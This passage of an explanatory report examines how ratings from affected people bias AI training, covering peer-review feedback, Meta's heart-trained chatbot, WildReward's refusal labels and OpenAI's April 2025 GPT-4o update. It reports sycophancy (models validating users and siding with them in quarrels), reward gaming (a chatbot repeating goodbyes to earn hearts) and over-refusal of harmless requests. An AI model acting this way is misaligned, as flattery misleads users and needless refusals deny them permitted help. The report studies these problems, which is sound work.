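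Another idea is to hide the verdict until the author has rated the review. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) propose in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* that conferences first release only the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions. Authors would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and how constructive the questions were, and only then see the weaknesses and the score. They could not change their ratings afterwards. Good ratings would help reviewers earn public badges, while persistently bad ones could lead to restrictions on reviewing or submitting papers.

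This would prevent simple retaliation, but authors can often guess a verdict from faint praise. They would also never rate the list of weaknesses, which contains much of what makes a rejecting review useful. Kim and colleagues recognise that reviewers might write long lists of strengths to please authors, and suggest a length limit. They also expect authors to give low ratings to reviews that merely list positive points, but the padding trial suggests this is optimistic.

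### AI reviews that carried no verdict

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports what authors and committee members thought of the reviews, based on 5,834 survey responses. Each response concerned one review, human or AI, and used a five-point scale.

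AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also found them more thorough. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical mistakes and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions. About 54% called the AI reviews useful and 20% disagreed. Authors' preferences were consistently stronger than committee members'.

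These results may not show that authors take criticism from an AI well, because the AI never rejected a paper. Its designers had instructed it to leave out scores and recommendations. Human reviewers still rated the papers, and authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase received the survey together with the decision. Comparing the AI and human reviews therefore also means comparing reviews without a verdict to reviews with one.

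Authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Outcome-induced bias would produce this pattern, since only authors had a reason to resent the human verdicts. It is probably not the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, although most of them had presumably received favorable human reviews. Some of that advantage may come from length, since respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, and padding in the NeurIPS trial raised scores for coverage more than for anything else. Participation was also voluntary. Authors sent in 2,500 responses about human reviews and only 575 about AI reviews, and those with a grievance against a human reviewer may have been the most eager to reply.

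The most common criticism in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance badly, and a verdict often depends on those judgments. An AI reviewer that also recommended rejection would be doing the part of the job that respondents trusted least, and would give authors a personal reason to rate it lower. The pilot is good evidence that people value AI feedback on their work, but it doesn't show how they would rate an AI that rejected that work.

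### Correcting ratings for the result

The NeurIPS study could measure the bias because people with no stake in the outcome had rated the same reviews. Most organisations have ratings only from the people affected, but they know what result each rater received. Wang and colleagues use those results to correct the ratings.

To their model of a rating as quality plus bias plus noise, the correction adds one assumption, which is that raters with better results have biases at least as favourable as those of raters with worse results. An accepted author's bias, for example, is never below a rejected author's. The analyst supplies only this order and does not need to know how large the biases are. The method then looks for the qualities $x_i$ and biases $b_{ij}$ that minimise

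$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-x_i-b_{ij})^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}^2$$

while respecting the order. Here $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th rating of item $i$, which could be a course or a reviewer. The first sum is whatever the estimated quality and bias leave unexplained, and the method treats it as noise. The second sum is a penalty on attributing ratings to bias, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. (This $\lambda$ has no connection with the penalty on wrongful grants in the benefits example.)

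When $\lambda=0$, bias is not penalized, so the method uses bias to explain as much of the ratings as it can. If several solutions fit equally well, it chooses the one with the smallest biases. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the estimated biases shrink to zero and the method returns the plain average of each item's ratings.

Suppose two reviewers each receive ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 from authors. But reviewer A rejected three of the four papers, and reviewer B rejected only one.

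| | Ratings from rejected authors | Ratings from accepted authors | Plain average | Estimate at λ = 0 | Estimate at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2, 4, 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Suppose both reviewers deserved a 5. Then the rejected author who gave A a 6 had a bias of +1, and the accepted author who gave B a 4 had a bias of −1. That breaks the rule that accepted authors are at least as favourably biased as rejected ones. The rule holds only if A deserves at least two points more than B. The smallest biases that satisfy it are zero, in which case A deserves a 6 and B a 4.

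That conclusion is too strong if the two awkward ratings were accidents, such as a rejected author in a good mood and an accepted author in a bad one. A larger $\lambda$ allows for more accidents, so the estimates move back towards 5. To choose $\lambda$, Wang and colleagues hold back about half of the ratings and fit the model to the rest with different values of $\lambda$. They predict each held-back rating using the estimated bias of the raters whose results were closest to those of the person who gave it, and keep the $\lambda$ that predicts best.

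They prove that, with enough ratings and under certain conditions, this procedure approaches the right answer when the ratings contain only bias or only noise. They have no such proof for a mixture, which is the realistic case. In simulations, the method beat plain averages when some courses had many more well-graded students than others. With both bias and noise, though, it often did noticeably worse than the best value of $\lambda$ would have. The most realistic test used real grades from ten sessions of a business statistics course, but simulated ratings. In that test, the correction worked better when it used students' exact grades than when it used only whether they had passed.

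Knowing the order of the biases is also much less informative than knowing their size. Suppose reviewer A deserves a 5 and B a 4, and every rejected author takes off one point while every accepted author adds one. A, who again rejected three papers of four, gets 4, 4, 4 and 6. B gets 3, 5, 5 and 5. Both average 4.5, and the method keeps that estimate for each even at $\lambda=0$, because it already fits the order of the biases. Comparing ratings separately among rejected and accepted authors would show that A leads by a point in both groups. This comparison works only when the items being rated have some outcomes in common, a restriction that also applies to the reweighted average that Wang and colleagues tested alongside their own method.

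A benefits agency could use either approach to compare two versions of its AI, since each version grants some claims and refuses others. Training a reward model is harder because the model has to score refusals, which only refused claimants rate. The assumed order then limits how far a refusal's true quality can be below a grant's, but not how far above.

### What corrected ratings can teach

If the agency overcomes all this and learns that a grant raises a claimant's rating by exactly 2 points and a refusal lowers it by the same amount, it can remove the bias completely. The figures below are invented.

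| Decision | Claimant's rating | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grant | 9 | 7 |
| Wrongful grant | 9 | 7 |
| Correct refusal, clear letter | 5 | 7 |
| Correct refusal, curt letter | 3 | 5 |
| Wrongful refusal, clear letter | 4 | 6 |

The correction helps a good deal because a wrongful grant no longer outscores a well-explained refusal. The AI can still learn to write clear letters, which is worth two points.

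But a tie gives the AI no reason to refuse Helen. If it already grants 40 ineligible claims, the corrected ratings will not reduce that number. They could increase it, because a wrongful grant still scores 7, while a correct refusal with a curt letter scores 5. The ratings contain a little information about wrongful refusals if people who were wrongly refused are somewhat angrier than others who were refused. But a claimant who doesn't know that a compensation payment is exempt from the savings limit would not be angrier, so that wrongful refusal would also score 7.

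The NeurIPS pairs show that this limit also applies to unaffected raters. In each pair, one reviewer wanted to accept a paper and the other wanted to reject it, and people with no stake in the paper rated the two reviews within a point of each other. Unless the paper was a toss-up, one of the reviewers was wrong. A review can be thorough, well argued and constructive and still reach the wrong verdict, so even a perfectly unbiased rating of its quality would not show which recommendation to follow. A chatbot developer who wants to relabel the bad ratings that users gave to valid refusals has the same difficulty, because someone must first decide which refusals were valid.

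Researchers have sometimes planted errors in papers so that they could check peer reviews against a known answer. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older study in which medical reviewers received a fictitious manuscript with planted flaws. Editors' ratings of the reviews correlated somewhat with how many of the flaws each reviewer had reported. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to insert 783 errors, one at a time, into copies of 120 published papers. The AAAI system's reviews identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the same kind of review written from a single prompt. The system ran on GPT-5, so current models would probably find more.

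Planting errors in a paper tests only part of a reviewer's judgment, because a paper can be free of mistakes and still not be worth publishing. The method suits benefit claims better, since the rules often determine the right answer. An agency could mix invented claims into the AI's workload, some a few hundred pounds over the savings limit and some with exempt compensation payments. It could then count the wrong approvals and wrong refusals without asking any claimant for a rating.

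## Chatbots trained on the reactions of users they refused

Planting cases with known answers is harder for developers of a general chatbot than for a benefits agency. Users ask for poems, tax advice and sometimes help with a crime, and no one can prepare known answers for every kind of request. Some developers have therefore tried to learn from what users do after reading a response. Meta trained versions of its AI assistant on users' heart emoji reactions, and Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on the messages users sent next.

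Most of the requests these chatbots refuse are harmful. Refusing to write a threatening letter protects others, and the user who wanted the letter is a rater affected by the refusal. Refusing to describe methods of self-harm may protect the user who asked.

### Meta's training on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a response to add a heart. Han and colleagues, who worked at Meta, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which they raised the share to 10%. They labelled a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. A user who ignores a refusal therefore gives it the bad label without having to complain, though nearly everything else the chatbot wrote gets the same label.

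Besides arguing that annotators may not share users' priorities, Han and colleagues checked which reactions correlated with new users still being active in their second week. They then chose hearts, whereas OpenAI has trained on thumbs ratings. A ten-point rise in the share of first-day responses that a user hearted went with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. A ten-point rise in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy chatting may both give more hearts and be more likely to stay.

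The reward model also predicted real users' reactions well. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, on a fixed set of prompts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried each version on real users. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned what users enjoy on average. But an average can be right while the scores for refusals are wrong, as with hospital ratings. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

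Meta trained three versions of the chatbot using three reward models. The first predicted whether a user would react to a response with a heart, and the second predicted which response expert annotators would find more helpful. The third, the safety reward, learned from experts' comparisons of responses to prompts with harmful intent. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

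| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests in a test | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Only the first row comes from deployed chatbots. The gains look smaller in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million responses to 1,100 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The other rows come from fixed sets of test prompts. Helpfulness fell by 4% and 16% as measured by the helpfulness reward model, but no person rated those responses.

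Much of the gain in hearts came from tone. The trained chatbots were more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The chatbot trained at the highest weight used the word in 2.8% of responses, up from 0.7%, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. This is ordinary over-optimisation, and developers can spot it by reading a few conversations. A missing refusal is harder to notice because the user got what they asked for.

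### Valid refusals and the separate safety reward

Han and colleagues report that the hearts reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals because users seldom react well to them. They tried to filter such examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this only slightly reduced the bias. They then gave up on major filtering and relied on the safety reward to counteract these examples.

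One likely reason for the disappointing result is that filtering removes evidence against good refusals without adding any for them. Even if the classifier had found every valid refusal without a heart, the remaining data would have contained very few refusals with one. The reward model would then have extrapolated its scores for refusals from other kinds of response, and short, disappointing messages rarely get hearts.

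It is hard to tell how well the safety reward worked. Unsafe answers became slightly more common in both heart-trained chatbots, although the weight on safety stayed the same. Users' dislike of refusals could explain both this increase and the small fall in refusals of harmless requests. However, tripling the weight on hearts did not increase unsafe answers further, and Han and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. They suggest instead that the amount of training is limited, so training for hearts leaves less for safety. All three chatbots had the safety reward, so the experiment can't show how many more unsafe answers there would have been without it.

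For an agency that decides claims, the larger problem is that a safety reward doesn't cover wrong decisions. Paying Helen when her savings are £1,000 over the limit is a mistake, but no safety expert would call it unsafe. The agency would need a reward for correct decisions, trained on independent checks, and would have to apply it to the same claims that claimants rate. Meta instead gave each reward model its own prompts. The safety reward scored responses to deliberately harmful prompts, and the hearts reward scored responses to everyday ones. If an everyday prompt should have been refused, only the hearts reward scored the response. In the benefits example, by contrast, claimants and experts compared the same drafts, so the experts' scores could cancel the claimants' preference.

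To stop the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which the hearts reward counts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test it. An agency could similarly count a claimant's rating only when the decision has passed an independent check. The AI would then get no reward for Helen's gratitude when it wrongly granted her claim, but her opinion of a letter that rightly refused her would still count.

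### WildReward: labels from the next message

A heart records only that somebody liked a response. The user's next message often gives more detail, such as that the code should have been in Python. Peng and colleagues collected such messages from WildChat, a public set of conversations between users and OpenAI's models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

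Peng and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort the follow-ups into five levels: rejecting the response, pointing out an error, unclear, engaging positively, and expressing satisfaction. The model had to choose "unclear" unless the evidence was strong. They reclassified about 12,000 unclear cases as positive because the same user had praised a response on a similar subject within two turns. They discarded the rest, which left about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

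The reward model learns to estimate the probability that a response's label, $y$, is above each level, and its score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the average label the model predicts. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between two scores is meaningful, but here a score of 1 always means near-certain rejection, so developers can compare responses to different prompts. The scale still measures satisfaction, so a correct refusal of Helen's claim could score close to 1.

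Peng and colleagues noticed this problem when they read 200 of the classified messages themselves. Some users had complained after the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. The researchers then used gpt-oss-120b to check the responses that users had rejected or corrected for refusals of harmful requests. When it found one, they treated the complaint as unjustified and corrected the label. This changed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the set.

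To measure the effect, they trained a smaller version of WildReward with and without the correction and tested both on the RM-Bench benchmark. Each test item pairs a better response with a worse one, and the reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, where refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
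| Harmless request, where answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in more than 70% of the pairs where it should have preferred a refusal. It had learned something close to "always answer". With the correction, it usually favoured refusing harmful requests, but it preferred a needless refusal to a helpful answer in 28% of the harmless pairs, up from 3%.

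The correction made the reward model favor refusals more overall, but it also widened the gap between harmful and harmless requests. The corrected model preferred refusing about 62 percentage points more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, up from about 25 points. Even so, if a needless refusal and a harmful answer count equally, the correction reduces total errors only where harmful requests make up more than about 29% of cases. If one request in a hundred were harmful and a chatbot followed the reward model's preferences exactly, the correction would cause about 40 needless refusals for every harmful answer it prevented. Some harmful answers are bad enough to justify that, but many are not.

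The influence of just 572 labels is surprising, especially since removing up to 60,000 suspect examples did little to reduce sycophantic agreement in the OLMo 3 research described earlier. Refusals are rare in WildChat and tend to use the same few phrases, so a few hundred examples may be most of what the reward model has to learn from, whereas agreement takes many more forms. The exact percentages may be unstable. Adding the 12,000 recovered positive labels raised accuracy on harmful requests by 22 points with the refusal correction and lowered it by 11 points without it, which is hard to explain unless small changes to the data can have large effects on the result.

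All of these figures describe a reward model choosing between prepared responses. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a chat model, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Those benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and open-ended requests, but did not test when the model should refuse. It is unknown whether the trained model became too willing to refuse or not willing enough.

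### What the correction misses

The correction depends on whether the request was harmful, and Helen's claim is harmless. Under Peng and colleagues' instructions, refusing a harmless request counts as a false refusal, so Helen's complaint would stand and the training data would record the correct decision as a bad one. An agency would have to ask instead whether the person was eligible, which requires an independent check of each disputed claim.

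The correction also covers only complaints, so if a chatbot helps with a harmful request and the user says thank you, the response keeps its good label. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these conversations, they saw users praising the chatbot for going along with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Those responses are the chatbot equivalent of wrongful grants that earn a thumbs-up. Checking praise as well as complaints would catch some of them, and would add little work if the check is automated.

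AI checkers are not neutral about refusals either. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that language models used as judges rated refusals on ethical grounds much more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data. The WildReward checker judged only the request, not the quality of the refusal. But if it labelled too many requests harmful, it would have approved some needless refusals, which may partly explain why accuracy on harmless requests fell to 72%.

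### How much people dislike a refusal

The most direct evidence comes from the public votes in Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two responses or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

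Many of those refusals probably deserved to lose, since about 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation software did not flag as unsafe, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The flagged prompts are a better test. On those, ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons, lost 43% and tied the rest. Leaving out ties, users preferred the other response about 80% of the time, which happens to be the preference for grants assumed in the benefits example. Users were more tolerant of refusals when the request concerned something illegal, but even then refusals lost about twice as often as they won. The other response was sometimes a refusal too, so users may prefer an actual answer more strongly than these figures show.

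After Pasch controlled for which models were competing, an increase of one standard deviation in the length of an ethical refusal was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Users may value a reason or an alternative, or they may just prefer longer text, a preference that padded peer reviews also exploited.

Experiments can separate the effect of a refusal's wording from the effect of the request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people either an innocent or a malicious reason for asking a question, showed them a prepared response and asked what they thought of it. Participants liked full answers best, whichever reason they had been given. They liked partial compliance next best, where the response gives general information but leaves out the usable details. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Chatbots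 seldom responded this way on their own, and six reward models scored it less favorably than users did.

Partial compliance suits some chatbot requests, such as a question about how a poison works, but it would be a bad way to refuse a benefit because it deliberately leaves out any statement of refusal. A claimant who received a friendly page about savings rules might not realise that the agency had turned them down, and so might never appeal. Training on ratings could favour this style because claimants who don't realise they were refused might be less likely to give a low rating.

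Explaining a refusal openly is more honest, and it helps somewhat. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate an AI's responses to 18 questions on a five-point scale. Some responses were true, some were false, and in most groups two or four were refusals. People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. Their satisfaction was about a point and a half higher for false answers than for refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

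When two of the 18 responses were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The reasons were short and generic, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, and may have sounded like excuses by the fourth refusal. A refusal letter that gave Helen's actual savings would be more informative.

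These refusals also differ from adverse decisions. The AI said it could not answer questions that had known answers, so participants had reason to dislike the refusals. The participants had not chosen the questions, and they lost nothing when the AI refused. Nahar and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about how people rate admissions of uncertainty than about how they rate denials. A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

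### Few complaints are about refusals

Although people dislike refusals, Liu and colleagues found that refusals cause only a small share of users' complaints. From each of two datasets, they sampled 1,000 responses that drew negative feedback, 1,000 that drew positive feedback and 1,000 at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between the groups. They concluded that users mostly complain about unsatisfactory answers.

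This means that most negative feedback on a chatbot has nothing to do with outcome-induced bias against refusals, and a developer who discarded all of it would lose a lot of information about real mistakes. But the finding that refusals were no more common among complaints is less certain. In WildChat, each group contained fewer than ten refusals, too few to reveal even a fairly large difference. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contained about 25, so a doubling would probably have been visible.

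The data also miss the reactions of users who leave after a refusal, because those users write no follow-up message. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the same two collections to estimate how often this happened with 15 deployed models, most of them now old. Chatbots' wording is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Kireyev compared what users did after refusals and after answers to near-identical prompts, focusing on prompts with at least a slight risk of harmful content.

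In 7 of the 13 cases with precise enough data, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, there was no distinguishable effect. The unadjusted gap between refused and answered users was often much larger, at 21 points for one model whose adjusted estimate was 3, because people who send risky prompts are more likely to leave anyway. The adjusted estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else about the prompts or users explains the difference. If they are right, some of the people who most disliked a refusal are missing from both Liu and colleagues' counts and WildReward's training data.

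Han and colleagues list whether a user continues the conversation as another signal that developers could train on. Training on it would discourage refusals in about half of the models that Kireyev measured, but could accidentally reward them in others. Among users who sent risky prompts to GPT-3.5, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Developers who counted any further message as a sign of satisfaction would be counting these attempts to get round the refusal.

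Even a small share of complaints can greatly harm training. The 572 labels in WildReward were 0.3% of the data, so a developer looking at overall complaint figures would have had little reason to examine them. In the benefits example, where the agency denies 420 of 1,000 claims, nearly all of the negative feedback would come from refusals.

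## Telling users they are wrong: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and later experiments

A chatbot can disappoint a user without refusing anything, such as when someone asks whether they were right to leave a friend out of a party and it says they were not. That answer is an adverse decision, and any rating of it comes from the user, not the friend. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users far too readily, and then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

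### How the update reached users

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of user feedback, and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A developer can weaken a reward this way without meaning to. In the benefits example, every increase in the claimants' share of the combined score reduces the experts' share.

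Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's tests with fixed prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. Thumbs ratings were therefore used both to train the model and to test it. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on such a test even if its answers haven't improved, and the other measures weren't independent checks either.

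OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before release. Some thought this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

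The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and described a clearer warning. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), also describes puzzling emails that company leaders received in March from people who had had "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The emails came weeks before the update, so the update probably worsened an existing problem.

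OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI blamed on user ratings

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second, more specific and more cautious account, OpenAI said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift, and that the other changes may also have contributed. It added that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

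OpenAI did not say that the ratings alone caused the problem, and it did not report training the same model without the new reward for comparison. Meta's test with hearts is better evidence about the effect of ratings alone, because it changed only the weight on users' reactions. The GPT-4o episode is more useful as evidence about oversight, since OpenAI had several kinds of test and let user approval decide whether to release the update.

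OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, test for sycophancy before each launch, take its testers' impressions more seriously, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop using ratings. Most of these measures would catch a model that had already learned to flatter, but would not change the reward used to train it. Measuring long-term satisfaction could change the reward. That might help when a denial protects the user, if users eventually notice that flattery has harmed them, but it would still not take into account the views of the friend left out of the party.

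Researchers had described the risk two years earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. They also found, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that preference models often favoured a convincingly written answer affirming a common misconception over a more accurate one. The models they studied are now very old, but the more recent tests by Shapira and colleagues suggest that the tendency persisted, though it was far from universal.

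### Asking a chatbot who was in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined sycophancy in personal advice rather than in answers to factual questions. It found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues' best-known figure comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum sided with the poster in none of these cases, but only because of how the researchers chose the posts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that the models had to answer with one of two labels, so random guessing would also have sided with the poster about half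 the time. A test would also need posts where the poster was in the right to distinguish a bias towards the user from poor judgment.

Another test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When a model clearly approved or disapproved, it approved 47% of the time. But the typical model did so for only about 1,400 statements, so explicit approval made up roughly one response in ten. In many of the other responses, the model may have approved implicitly, for example by helping without comment.

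Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel and read a reply that either sided with them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of getting the supportive version, in points on seven-point scales.

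| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. Three-quarters of those whose adviser had said they were in the wrong apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those whose adviser had taken their side.

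The supportive chatbot changed people's view of who was right in their own quarrels by a full point, but their ratings favored it by only about a third as much as the NeurIPS authors' ratings favored reviews that recommended acceptance. A developer who looked only at ratings would see a slightly better product and miss the change in users' views.

Outcome-induced bias may not explain all of even the 0.46-point gap. According to the preprint, the researchers in the third experiment told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Nobody checked who had been at fault, so the critical chatbot presumably condemned some people who had behaved well, and their low ratings of it would have been fair.

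The imagined quarrels avoid this problem, because Reddit's readers had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. The gap in ratings was larger for these quarrels, even though participants had no personal stake in them. Participants may have disagreed with Reddit's readers, which would fit Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that some raters prefer a mistaken answer because they share the mistake.

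A chatbot could not easily avoid the problem by declining to judge. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which is partly why their experiments had no neutral condition. Asking users whether the chatbot was fair might not help either. Participants described the supportive chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one, and those who thought their chatbot more objective were more strongly influenced by it.

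Supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Telling users they are wrong can protect both them, since they may keep a friend by apologising, and the friend, who never sees the conversation. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions immediately afterwards, so it is unknown how many people apologised or were later glad that the chatbot had criticised them.

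### Approval of conversations that may weaken a user's judgment

Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in ratings of its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to flag conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. Some users, for example, asked for the exact words to send to a partner and copied them. The most common kind of severe case, involving false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

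The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

A few conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In these, approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or its moral verdicts, often with some expression of regret ("it wasn't me"), but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Users therefore gave low ratings mainly when they had noticed the harm. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that the neighbours are spying on them will probably be grateful for the help, and asking for the rating later may not change that.

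Because these comparisons are between different conversations, and each rating covers a whole conversation, they do not show how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, so differences in how much people enjoy talking about each subject do not fully explain it.

They also tested whether training would push Claude towards the responses users seemed to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky responses, generated 32 responses to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly barely changed the share of risky responses, so this reward model neither reinforced the users' apparent preference nor counteracted it. However, the model that classified the responses sometimes labelled near-identical ones differently, and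 this noise could hide a modest effect in either direction.

### When agreement is kind, or is what the user wants

Some of this approval is justified. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings may reflect a robust human wish to defer. Someone who asks for a ready-made message to a landlord and sends it unchanged may have got what they needed. A developer who trained against that thumbs-up would be overruling the user for the user's own good, based only on a classifier's estimate of what people ought to want.

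Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection to Cheng and colleagues' work in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepts that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on users' preferences, but doubts that popular online comments and expert advice are the right comparison, since people also flatter one another in ordinary life. Simanaitis, in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), quotes Meng's warning that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less useful.

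In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right human comparison for an AI depends on its role, such as editor or neutral outsider. They compared the AI with people who had no stake in the quarrel because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. They found similar results when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit's readers. They leave open whether friends of the person asking would have answered differently.

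The reply is convincing for someone who asks a chatbot who was at fault, since that person is asking for an outside opinion, but less so for someone who has just been through a break-up and wants comfort. Thumbs ratings do not record which of the two the user wanted.

A chatbot might be able to give an unwelcome verdict kindly. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. A warm tone therefore need not weaken an honest verdict's effect on the reader. Whether a developer can train a model to be warm without also making it agree is a separate question.

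### Models trained to be warm

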